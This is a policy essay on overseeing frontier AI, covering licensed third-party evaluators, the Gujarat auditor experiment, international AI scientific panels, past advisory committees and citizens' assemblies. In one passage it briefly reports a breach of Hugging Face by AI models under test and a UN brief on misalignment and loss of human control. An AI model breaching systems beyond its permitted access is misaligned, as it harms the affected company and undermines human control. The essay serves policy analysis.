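A "regulatory market" would keep the private specialists but put them under public control. The government would decide which risks are unacceptable and license private organisations to check for them. Each AI company would have to use a licensed verifier, and the government would inspect the verifiers and withdraw the licence of any that did poor work. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed this system in 2019, hoping that verifiers would compete to find better and cheaper ways of checking.

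California considered a version of this in 2025. As first written, its bill SB 813 would have let the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers a defence against some injury lawsuits. The bill did not pass. Fathom still campaigns for the idea, and Amodei's November plan includes government-licensed testers. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans that rely on outside assessors in some form.

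Licensing would solve part of the staffing problem, since the government would need only enough experts to supervise a few verifiers, not to examine every model. It could also give verifiers a legal right to the evidence. But companies might choose the most lenient verifier, and verifiers might compete to be lenient. If certification gave companies a defence against lawsuits, a lenient certificate would be even more valuable. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly built system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

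### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Economists have tested that danger in a field experiment. The Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to submit yearly audits since 1996. The factories hired and paid private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the state regulator.

This system already used licensed private verifiers, under rules that looked strict. Each audit team had to renew its certificate every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose the certificate. Even so, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that, according to auditors and plants, a plant could buy an audit for as little as 200 to 300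 dollars. That was less than a proper audit cost at most plants, so some auditors were probably inventing their readings.

The experiment ran for two years and included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly put half the plants in each region under new rules, which changed four things:

1. The plant had to use an auditor assigned at random.
2. The auditor received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
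3. An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeated ones.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new rules made a false report 80% less likely, a drop of 23 percentage points. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

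The factories also cut their pollution by a modest average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the plants with the highest readings cut it most. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for those plants, which presumably expected it to act on honest reports.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They have some weaker evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

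### Who should assign and pay AI evaluators

Gujarat's old system suggests that licensing may not keep AI evaluators honest. Plants chose and paid their auditors, and false reporting was widespread even though the auditors needed certificates, were rotated and could lose their licences. The White House's demand that frontier developers hire outside safety auditors by 31 December would apparently also let the companies choose their auditors.

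METR is in a better position than the Gujarat auditors because it takes no fee from Anthropic, and its May review shows that it will criticise the company in public. But Anthropic still decides whether to give it access. Several proposals would change who pays evaluators, and some would also change who chooses them.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Remaining pressure to be lenient |
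|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | A strict auditor loses the client |
| METR at Anthropic | The company, by granting access | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies tokens | The company may not invite a strict evaluator back |
| Industry fund | Depends on the fund's rules | AI companies together | Companies that control the fund can favour lenient evaluators |
| Anthropic's June framework | Random assignment in some cases, otherwise the company | A common fund | Some evaluators still need a company to choose them |
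| Gujarat, new rules | Random assignment | A central pool, with extra pay for accuracy | Much less, provided that someone repeats the measurements honestly |

Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes the industry fund because donations are unpredictable and too small to support enough evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading companies' own association, would start the fund. Pooling the money would stop any single company from cutting off a critic, but the companies could still do so together. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) would instead create an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. That is closer to Gujarat's central pool, especially if the clearinghouse also assigned the evaluators.

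Copying the whole Gujarat design would be difficult. Random assignment works when there are many competent auditors, but for several of the main dangers, only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier model. It could mean asking a biosecurity group to judge whether a model might escape human control. A sensible alternative would be for a public body to choose among the qualified evaluators for each risk and change them every few years.

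The repeated measurements would be even harder to copy, because two expert teams can study the same AI company and honestly disagree, whereas a second inspector who measures the same chimney can expect nearly the same result. A second AI team could rerun a benchmark or check how the first had counted survey answers, as METR did in May, but it could not check a judgement such as METR's 80% estimate against a known answer. Paying evaluators for accuracy would therefore work only for the parts of the job that someone can repeat, and might tempt them to neglect the rest. For the judgements, the best available check is probably a second evaluator with equal access and freedom to dissent.

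None of these payment schemes gives an evaluator the right to enter a company. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing an assessment that embarrassed it slightly, but a company with more to hide could refuse, and the evaluator could not force it to agree. In Gujarat, a plant that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. A law for AI could require companies to admit an evaluator chosen by a public body, and to keep admitting it after an unfavourable report.

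European law comes closest to this. Under the AI Act, the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf, and can fine a company that refuses them access. The experts can come from private organisations or from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission's AI Office has held a workshop on what should make an evaluator count as qualified and independent (European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*).

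## The case for scientific panels, and their record in other fields

While an embedded evaluator examines one company's systems, a scientific panel gathers what evaluators, universities and companies have found and tells governments how strong the evidence is. Two international panels already do this for AI, but they can only advise. Scientists have held stronger positions in other fields, including a legal right to review every American power reactor. Officials have sometimes followed their advice and sometimes ignored it, and in 1995 the US Congress closed its own scientific advisory office.

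### Why give scientists a formal place

Governments that disagree about the facts will struggle to agree on rules. If one government believes that AI models will soon carry out serious cyberattacks on their own and another thinks this is company hype, their negotiators will argue about whose experts are right. A joint assessment can settle part of that argument in advance. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) call shared scientific understanding a precondition for the progress countries have made on climate change, biodiversity and radiation, though they accept that it doesn't guarantee cooperation. A joint assessment also removes the excuse of ignorance. "We can no longer say we did not know," António Guterres said when the UN's AI panel published its first report (UN News, 2026).

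In that report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) finds that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Without a scientific panel's assessment, their ministers would have to rely on the companies, or on the American and Chinese governments, which both want their own industries to succeed.

A panel can also make a government explain itself. In June, the Commerce Department blocked two Anthropic models. If it had first had to wait for a committee of scientists to publish an opinion, it could still have blocked them, but Anthropic, the public and perhaps a judge could have compared the decision with the evidence.

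Finally, scientists can speak without representing a company or a government. Employees of an AI company have a product to defend, and civil servants answer to a minister. University researchers have ties to industry too, but a panel can require its members to declare them and can balance one member's interests against another's.

These benefits do not require the power to block a model, so a panel is much harder to misuse than a licensing agency. But a panel can't settle whether a risk is worth taking, because that depends on people's values as well as on the evidence.

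### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, adopting the resolution without a vote. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (UN General Assembly, 2025), calls for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year and lets the panel publish shorter briefs when it sees fit. The panel summarises existing research and does no experiments, and its mandate excludes military AI.

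The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. There were more than 2,600 candidates, according to the Philippine newspaper Inquirer. Three UN bodies reviewed them before Guterres recommended 40 to the General Assembly. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer, none could work for the UN, and all had to declare their conflicts of interest. The United States and China have two members each. Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, co-chair the panel.

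The assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against (Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026)). An American representative said the country would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. The panel has no authority over AI, so the American objection makes more sense as a worry about what its reports might lead to.

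Governments had also argued over how independent the panel should be from them. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have more say in nominating experts. Wealthier countries opposed any channel through which governments might influence the panel, and largely won.

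Almost everyone agreed that the panel should be independent of large technology companies, but Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a big American technology firm. The resolution also encourages private companies to donate, provided the donations are public, so an AI company could help pay for the panel that assesses its products.

The panel first met in March and published a preliminary report on 1 July. The report represents a "broad consensus", which means that no member has to endorse every point. It covers topics from farming to child safety and gives fairly little space to oversight, but it finds that the institutions needed to assess AI independently "remain embryonic". Governments and companies already use more than 40 types of instrument to govern AI, such as laws, standards and codes of ethics, but rarely measure whether these instruments work.

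The panel's most useful pages may be those on what it does not know. For example, it cannot yet say how much AI increases the risk of an engineered pandemic, or whether the time AI saves on individual tasks will make whole economies more productive. A government that reads these pages at least learns which of its policies rest on guesses. The first full report is due in 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

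In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on the summer's breach of the AI company Hugging Face by models that OpenAI was testing. The brief appeared about two months after the incident, which is fast for a UN body. The panel drew on the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and earlier research. It reviewed safety practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options, but made no recommendations. The press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, describes the panel's findings as "not subject to UN review or approval".

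But the panel could interpret only information that others had already obtained, because the resolution gives it no right to a company's records. The resolution also doesn't require governments to respond to the panel's reports. The panel does present its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting, and its co-chairs can answer questions in the General Assembly up to twice a year.

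The next dialogue takes place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, have to find "common understandings" among governments on the priorities for international governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The talks need an agenda, and the panel's 2027 report could supply one. A UN review follows in September 2027, when the General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's mandate.

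### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the older of the two assessments, which governments asked for at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. The latest edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February. More than 30 people wrote it, most of them from universities and research institutes. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, provided the secretariat.

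Governments influence this report through an advisory panel, with members nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The nominees comment on a draft, but give "technical feedback only", and the writers decide what to change. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI comment on the same terms. In 2024 the Irish nominee thought an interim edition "excessively negative" in tone. Pouget and colleagues report that the nominee could publish a short dissent but could not make Bengio alter the text.

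The 2026 edition is narrower than its predecessor. It concentrates on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, partly because the UN panel covers wider concerns. The narrower scope lets the writers go into more technical depth than the UN panel can.

Even a yearly report goes out of date quickly. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. At the estimated rate of a doubling every four to seven months, the length of those tasks would have reached between 80 minutes and nearly three hours by December.

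The two assessments also share some of their experts. Besides Bengio, the computer scientists Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir sit on the UN panel and are senior advisers to the safety report. When the two bodies agree, as they do about the difficulty of acting before the evidence is complete, their opinions are therefore not wholly independent. Bengio also signed the October letter on containment, so a government that dislikes a finding can point out that the chair has taken sides on policy. That doesn't make the finding wrong, but a neutral chair would give critics fewer grounds for objection.

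Pouget and colleagues had recommended that the UN involve governments closely in a slow, broad report while independent scientists elsewhere produced a fast, narrow one. They warned that a purely scientific UN process could dilute the material on risk and still fail to win governments' support. The General Assembly chose a scientist-led process anyway, so there are now two expert-led assessments of AI and none that governments have approved.

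### What happens when governments approve the text

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) shows what government approval would involve. Its scientists write long reports from the published research, along with a short summary for policymakers. Delegates from the 195 member governments go through the summary line by line and keep a sentence only if they all accept it. The scientists attend and can refuse wording that the full report does not support.

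At a meeting in Madrid in November 1995, delegates spent hours on one sentence about whether people were changing the climate. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, both major oil exporters, resisted a strong statement. The scientists had called the human influence "appreciable", and the delegates tried many adjectives before settling on "discernible". The final wording was weaker, but because both countries had accepted it, they could hardly dismiss it as the opinion of a few researchers when governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol two years later.

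Governments' acceptance of a panel's report doesn't always last. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a report on limiting global warming to 1.5°C. Two months later, at a climate conference in Poland, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report.

The process is also slow. Pouget and colleagues say a full IPCC cycle takes five to seven years, so an account of what the newest AI models can do would be years out of date before governments approved it. They also note that critics have accused the IPCC of being too optimistic for the sake of compromise. Oweke says approval has become harder as climate change has become more political.

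Line-by-line approval would therefore suit only a small part of the science of AI. Governments could usefully approve a definition of a containment failure, for instance, or a scale for grading its severity. An international incident register would need both, and neither should change much from year to year. Governments should leave estimates of what the newest models can do to scientists who can publish within weeks.

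### A committee that the reactor regulator cannot skip

The US Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards got its legal powers because the government once ignored its advice. In June 1956 the committee told the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, that it had too little information to be sure a reactor planned near Detroit could run without endangering the public. The reactor was a new design, a "fast breeder" that would produce more fuel than it used. The commission issued a construction permit in August and kept the committee's report from the public.

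Members of Congress were furious when they found out, and in 1957 they wrote the committee into law. Since then it has had to review every application to build or operate a commercial power reactor, and its report goes into the public record except for any classified parts. The regulator appoints up to 15 members for four-year terms. They read the applicant's safety analysis and question its engineers, but they can't refuse a licence.

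The new law came too late for the reactor near Detroit. The Supreme Court upheld the reactor's permit in 1961. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and part of the core melted, but nobody was hurt.

The committee had more effect on the much larger reactors that companies were planning by then. While reviewing Dresden 3 in Illinois and Indian Point 2 in New York in 1966, its members worried that a melting core might break through the containment building. They pressed for better emergency cooling, and the designers strengthened those systems. The members had leverage because companies needed the committee's report to get a permit. They were less forceful on the wider problem of core melting, and agreed not to send a separate letter they had drafted when the commission promised a task force.

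Outside scientists are sometimes less cautious than a regulator's own staff. In October 1964 the committee concluded that a company could safely build a reactor at Bodega Head in California, close to the San Andreas fault. The commission's staff disagreed. The commission published both opinions, and the company gave up the site within days. Public disagreement among the experts probably did more to stop the reactor than either opinion would have alone.

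The committee's legal status still protects it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over reactor regulation in 1975, to cut the committee's work to the minimum required by law. That minimum includes the licence reviews, which only Congress can abolish.

### A committee that scientists asked for

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists around the world to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They feared, for example, that the experiments might create bacteria that resisted antibiotics or carried cancer genes. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, to set up an advisory committee.

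The pause held until February 1975, when about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume under containment matched to its likely danger. The NIH turned this agreement into detailed guidelines in 1976. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee reviewed the riskier experiments and advised the NIH director on changing the rules. It began as a panel of scientists, but by the end of the 1970s members of the public filled about a third of the seats.

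The committee's influence came from the NIH's money. An institution that broke the guidelines could lose its grants. The NIH did withdraw some funding from Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, after he treated two patients abroad with altered DNA without approval in 1980. Private companies that took no NIH money followed the guidelines voluntarily.

As experiments failed to produce the feared organisms, the committee recommended loosening the containment rules, and by the early 1980s most of the work needed no special review. This offers some reassurance to people who fear that early rules for AI would outlast the reasons for them.

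The committee then turned to gene therapy, where it debated individual trials in public. In 1995 it considered a University of Pennsylvania trial in which doctors would use a modified virus to carry a gene into patients' livers. Members were uneasy about infusing the virus directly into the liver, and the researchers agreed to put it into the bloodstream instead. The FDA later had them switch back to infusing it directly into the liver. Nobody told the committee, which was being reorganised and lost its power to approve trials in 1997.

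Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old in the trial, died in September 1999, four days after his infusion. No one can say whether the other route would have saved him. But the committee had won a safety condition in public, and another agency had dropped it without having to give the committee a reason. A committee that relies on other people to report problems may also see very few of them. An inquiry into similar trials after Gelsinger's death found that researchers had promptly reported only 39 of 691 serious adverse events to the NIH, though its guidelines required prompt reporting.

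In 2019 the NIH stopped using the committee to review individual gene therapy trials, renamed it, and broadened its brief to cover emerging technologies. The NIH ended these reviews partly because the FDA and local safety committees already reviewed the trials and gene therapy had become an established treatment for a few diseases.

AI scientists often cite Asilomar as a model. Berg and his colleagues were among the people doing the experiments, so they could start the pause by stopping their own work, and a public funder could enforce the rules that followed. The 420 signatories of the October letter lack this advantage, because most frontier AI research takes place in companies that do not depend on public grants. A committee on frontier AI would need a law or some other leverage over the companies, such as conditions on government contracts.

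### How often the medicines regulator departs from advice

The FDA's advisory committees are the easiest to study because they vote. The agency gives each committee of outside doctors, statisticians and other experts the company's evidence and the FDA's analysis of it. The members discuss both in public for a day or two, then vote on questions the agency wrote.

Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross compared these votes from 2008 to 2015 with what the FDA did next. In a 2019 article in *The Milbank Quarterly*, they found that the agency departed from the committees' recommendations 22% of the time. In about three-quarters of those cases the FDA was stricter than the committee, for example by refusing a drug that the members had supported.

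The figures do not show that the committees changed the other 78% of decisions. The agency had read the same data as the committees and might have reached the same conclusion without asking them. The figures also exclude cases where officials changed their minds before the vote because they expected a hostile meeting.

The FDA's approval of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab shows how an agency can bypass its advisory committee's clear answer. In November 2020 the committee considered whether one successful trial could count as the main evidence that the drug worked, given that a second trial had failed. Ten members voted no and one was uncertain. In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug on grounds it had not asked the committee about. It reasoned that the drug cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain and that this was reasonably likely to help patients.

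Three committee members resigned in protest. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, decided to pay for the drug almost exclusively in clinical trials, and the manufacturer stopped selling it in 2024. Medicare studied the evidence itself, so its decision was not due to the committee alone. But the committee's public vote had made the weakness of the case for the drug widely known and given other institutions a reason to examine the evidence themselves.

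The FDA is also largely free not to consult a committee. Since 2007, before approving a drug with a wholly new active ingredient, it has had to either consult one or explain why it did not. Having to explain has not deterred the agency much from skipping this step. C. Joseph Ross Daval and colleagues reported in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2023 that committees had reviewed 55% of the new drugs approved in 2010 but only 6% of those approved in 2021.

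### Scientists who worked for Congress

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 as its own source of technical advice. The office eventually had about 200 staff and a budget of around $22 million a year. Its board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, chose which studies to approve and could subpoena documents. Panels of outside experts advised the staff, who wrote about 750 reports on subjects from acid rain to nuclear war. The staff set out options for Congress but normally did not say which was best.

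In 1983 the office reviewed the research on lie detectors and found little to support using them to screen employees. Its review became a standard reference in the debate that followed, and in 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using the tests. The office had answered a factual question that legislators needed to settle.

In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter, later the US defence secretary, wrote a paper for the office on President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles from space. He concluded that the chance of a near-perfect defence was too remote to be a basis for policy. The Pentagon demanded that the office withdraw the paper, but the office had outside experts check it and then stood by it. Congress kept funding the programme, but gave it less money than Reagan wanted. The paper had assessed whether the plan could protect the whole population, but many supporters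 wanted it for other reasons, such as putting pressure on the Soviet Union.

Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994 after promising to shrink government, and Congress's own budget was an obvious place to start. Critics of the office said that its reports were slow and that other bodies could do the work. Some Republicans also still resented its missile defence studies. Congress ended the office's funding, and it closed in September 1995. The law that created the office is still in force, so Congress could reopen it by funding it again.

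The office had good scientists and strong rights to information. But no committee of Congress had to consult it before passing a bill, so few members needed it to do their jobs. The reactor committee has survived since 1957 with fewer staff, probably in part because a reactor can't get a licence without its report.

### When advice has effect

These bodies differ in whether officials had to consult them, what they could see and whether anyone had to answer them. All of them have published their work, so publication does not explain why some had more influence than others.

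| Body | Did officials have to consult it? | Could it see unpublished material? | Did officials have to answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel on AI | No | No right to it | No |
| International AI Safety Report | No | No right to it | No |
| Climate panel | No, but governments approve its summaries | No right to it | No |
| Reactor committee | Yes, on every power reactor licence | Yes, the applicant's safety case | Not by law, though staff usually reply |
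| Recombinant DNA committee, before 1997 | Yes, on the riskier experiments | Yes, the research plans | The NIH published its decisions |
| FDA committees | Yes for wholly new drugs, unless the agency explains why not | Yes, company data and FDA analysis | The FDA must record its reasons |
| Office of Technology Assessment | No | Yes, its board could issue subpoenas | No |

A duty to consult seems to matter most. It prevents officials from avoiding the experts when they expect unfavorable advice, and it gives the applicant a reason to satisfy the experts. It works only if the advice comes before the decision and covers the grounds on which officials decide. The FDA consulted its advisers before it decided on aducanumab, but their advice did not cover the grounds for its decision.

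Access to documents determines whether a panel can add anything. The reactor committee could ask about a weakness in a design before anyone had built the reactor, but the UN panel had to wait for OpenAI and Hugging Face to describe their own breach. METR has seen far more, but it cannot share what Anthropic redacted, and neither AI panel has a right to ask for that material.

A duty to reply is rarer, and the best evidence for it comes from air pollution regulation. The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to explain any important difference between a rule it proposes and the advice of its scientific committee. In 2006 the agency kept its annual limit for fine particles at 15 micrograms per cubic metre, although the committee had advised 13 to 14. Three years later a federal court sent the limit back to the agency because it had not adequately explained why 15 was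 enough to protect public health. In 2012 the agency lowered the limit to 12.

The scientists had no power to set the limit, but because the official had to explain the decision, a judge could examine the reasoning. The remedy took six years, though, and an AI company may release several generations of models in that time. A duty to explain would help with frontier AI only if the official had to meet it before the decision took effect.

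The European Union's AI Act provides for a scientific panel that can send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a serious risk. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from the company. The Commission can refuse the request or decide not to act on the alert, but the experts can at least take their concerns directly to an agency that can withdraw a model.

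If Congress creates a regulator with power to block models, it could also attach a committee like the one for reactors. The regulator would have to consult the committee before approving or blocking a frontier model. Members would read the same unredacted evidence as the officials, under a duty of secrecy, and publish a letter omitting only dangerous or commercially sensitive information. The deciding official would reply in writing. If the reasons were classified, the full exchange could go to the congressional intelligence committees.

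Such a review need not take long. Pfizer asked the FDA to authorise its Covid-19 vaccine on 20 November 2020. The agency's committee met in public on 10 December, and the FDA authorised the vaccine the next day. The White House already asks for 30 days to examine a model, so a three-week review would fit. The FDA could move that quickly because its staff had followed the trials for months and the committee already existed. A panel recruited after each new model appeared would be much slower.

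Giving a committee's advice legal weight also gives others a reason to try to control the committee. American insurers must generally cover the vaccines that a federal advisory committee recommends. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 of its members and appointed others, several of whom had criticised vaccines. A law for an AI committee should therefore give members fixed terms, allow dismissal only for misconduct, and let bodies such as the national academies nominate some members, so that neither the president nor the companies could replace the whole committee at once.

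## The case for letting citizens decide

A scientific panel can estimate how likely an AI model is to cause a disaster, but its members have no special knowledge of how much risk is worth taking. That depends on what people value, and a scientist's values count no more than anyone else's. Some political theorists therefore want ordinary citizens, picked by lottery, to decide how fast frontier AI should advance.

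### Facts and values in a decision about risk

Even if every expert agreed that a new model had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a pandemic and would probably bring a cancer cure forward by five years, they could still disagree about whether to release it. Someone with cancer might accept the risk, while the parent of a healthy child might not. A virologist could explain the risk better than either of them but would not know better than they do whether it was worth taking.

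Who benefits also matters. The company's owners would collect much of the profit, while a pandemic would kill people in countries that had no say in the release. Hélène Landemore (2026), a Yale political scientist who studies citizens' assemblies, argues in the podcast *Scaling Laws* that elected officials, technical experts and AI companies should not decide by themselves what AI is for.

Facts and values are hard to separate completely. An expert who calls a model "safe" has decided how much risk is small enough to ignore. Someone who designs a safety test has to decide which is worse, passing a dangerous model or holding back a harmless one. Leaving the science to scientists therefore also leaves them some of the value judgements.

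### Two conditions for superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until two conditions are met: scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep the result under control, and the public strongly supports it. Either scientists or the public could therefore keep the ban in place by withholding their support. More than 71,000 people have signed the statement, including Yoshua Bengio, who said that the public needs "a much stronger say" in such decisions, as Nolan (2025) reports in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI*.

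The signatories do not say who would judge whether either condition had been met. Strong support could mean a majority in an American opinion poll or two-thirds of voters in a worldwide referendum. The scientific condition also requires a value judgement, because researchers would have to agree on how safe is safe enough.

In March 2026 the institute published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a list of 33 principles that a coalition had ratified in New Orleans. Its supporters include Steve Bannon, once President Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. One principle repeats the two conditions. Another is that decisions about AI's role in transforming work and society "require democratic support, not unilateral corporate or government decree". The declaration also calls for independent overseers who could prohibit highly autonomous systems before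 anyone develops them, which would be an approval power. It does not specify how people would give or withhold democratic support, so an election, a referendum or a citizens' assembly could all qualify.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Polls are the cheapest way to find out what the public wants, and recent American polls consistently show that most people want more control over AI. Millman (2026) reports in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* that distrust of large technology companies also crosses party lines. Poll results vary much more on who should have that control.

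Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC survey. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, published *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) tested the declaration's own principles. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports a survey for Harvard's Center for American Political Studies.

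| Poll | Who answered | What they were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labow | 2,140 US adults, 24–28 September 2026; margin of error 2.9 points | Whether AI in the US is developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly, about 25% right |
| Navigator Research | Americans, October 2026 | Which three entities they most trust to regulate AI | Independent experts 48%; a new federal agency 33%; AI companies 21%; an international organisation 21% |
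| MediaPost | US voters, published October 2026 | Whether a bipartisan government agency should regulate AI | 74% in favour |
| Future of Life Institute | 1,004 likely US voters, online, 19–20 February 2026; margin of error 4.7 points | Whether to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be safe and controllable, with strong public support | 69% agree, 9% disagree |

In one poll, 74% of respondents supported an agency, but in another only a third put it among their three most trusted regulators. The two results are compatible, since people can support an agency and still trust independent experts more.

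The Future of Life Institute's questions also made agreement easy. In one, 80% of voters chose a description of AI that protects children, privacy and human control, while 10% chose a description of fast progress with few rules. Few people would vote against protecting children. After an earlier poll, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. According to Nolan, the poll had found that 5% supported the existing unregulated development. The more direct figure was the 64% who wanted no superintelligence until it was provably safe and controllable.

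Pollsters usually collect quick answers to questions people have thought little about. Respondents don't have to weigh trade-offs, such as a slower cancer cure against a smaller chance of a pandemic. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, concludes that polls give only broad indications of how people would judge particular proposals. A citizens' assembly gives its members time to learn about the choice and argue about it. Supporters of assemblies can also point to the AP-NORC poll, in which 39% trusted neither main party to handle AI well.

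### Landemore's global assembly

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposed a global citizens' assembly, independent of the AI companies and of national governments. The proposal came on 23 September, eleven days after Dario Amodei called for slower development and Sam Altman agreed. Audrey Tang is Taiwan's cyber ambassador and was its first digital minister.

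Landemore and Tang see two races, one between companies and one between the United States and China. They compare both to a "stag hunt", a game theory scenario where hunters can catch a stag only if all of them cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag and settles for a hare only if the others seem likely to abandon the hunt.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each country and racing is worth 3 whatever the rival does, while a country that slows down alone gets nothing. Slowing down is then the better choice only if a country thinks its rival is more than 75% likely to do the same. Landemore and Tang want to raise that confidence through inspections and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators that AI companies hire, using risk thresholds the companies wrote, would not reassure a rival company,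 let alone a rival government, which explains the demand for independence from both companies and governments.

The argument depends on countries preferring a shared slowdown to winning. If overtaking a rival that had slowed down were worth 5, each country would do better to race even if it trusted the other completely. An assembly could then change the outcome only by changing what governments want, perhaps by making racing embarrassing.

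Landemore had described a fuller process in August, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. It has three stages:

1. AI chatbots ask hundreds of millions of users what they want from the technology and what it should never do, and produce a draft within months.
2. People from many countries discuss the draft with each other online, with AI systems as facilitators.
3. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, pass their results to a global assembly, which can accept, change or replace the draft.

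Citizens' assemblies choose members by sortition, a lottery that organisers usually adjust so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and education. A global lottery is harder because there is no list of the world's residents. For a climate assembly in 2021, organisers picked 100 places at random, favouring densely populated areas. Local groups then found candidates in those places for a second lottery.

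Landemore proposes that the UN convene the global assembly, but does not say who would choose its experts. The assembly's decision would carry the same kind of authority as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce the decision, but governments and campaigners could cite it. A country that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or favourable chip supplies. Landemore admits that many countries violate the human rights declaration daily.

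The August plan also partly conflicts with the September demand for independence, because its first stage would run on the AI companies' own products. Landemore cites an *Economist* investigation of 25 leading models, which found that they often express more extreme values than the average person and understate moral differences between societies. A company's model could therefore distort the draft without anyone intending it. Landemore accepts the compromise because no government or UN body can reach so many people so quickly, and she expects the later stages to correct the draft.

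### What happened in Ireland and France

Ireland's assembly on abortion is the best-known success. Since 1983 the constitution had given a fetus a right to life equal to the pregnant woman's, which made abortion illegal in almost all cases. From November 2016, 99 citizens, chaired by a Supreme Court judge, spent five weekends on the subject. They heard from doctors, lawyers and campaigners on both sides. In April 2017, 87% voted against keeping the constitutional clause in full, and 64% wanted women to be able to have an abortion without giving a reason.

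A parliamentary committee then studied the recommendations and supported abortion without a stated reason up to 12 weeks. Voters removed the ban in May 2018 by 66.4% to 33.6%, and the new law passed that December. The law followed the assembly on the main question but was stricter on others. For example, parliament left out later abortions for serious but non-fatal fetal abnormalities, which 80% of the assembly's members had wanted to allow.

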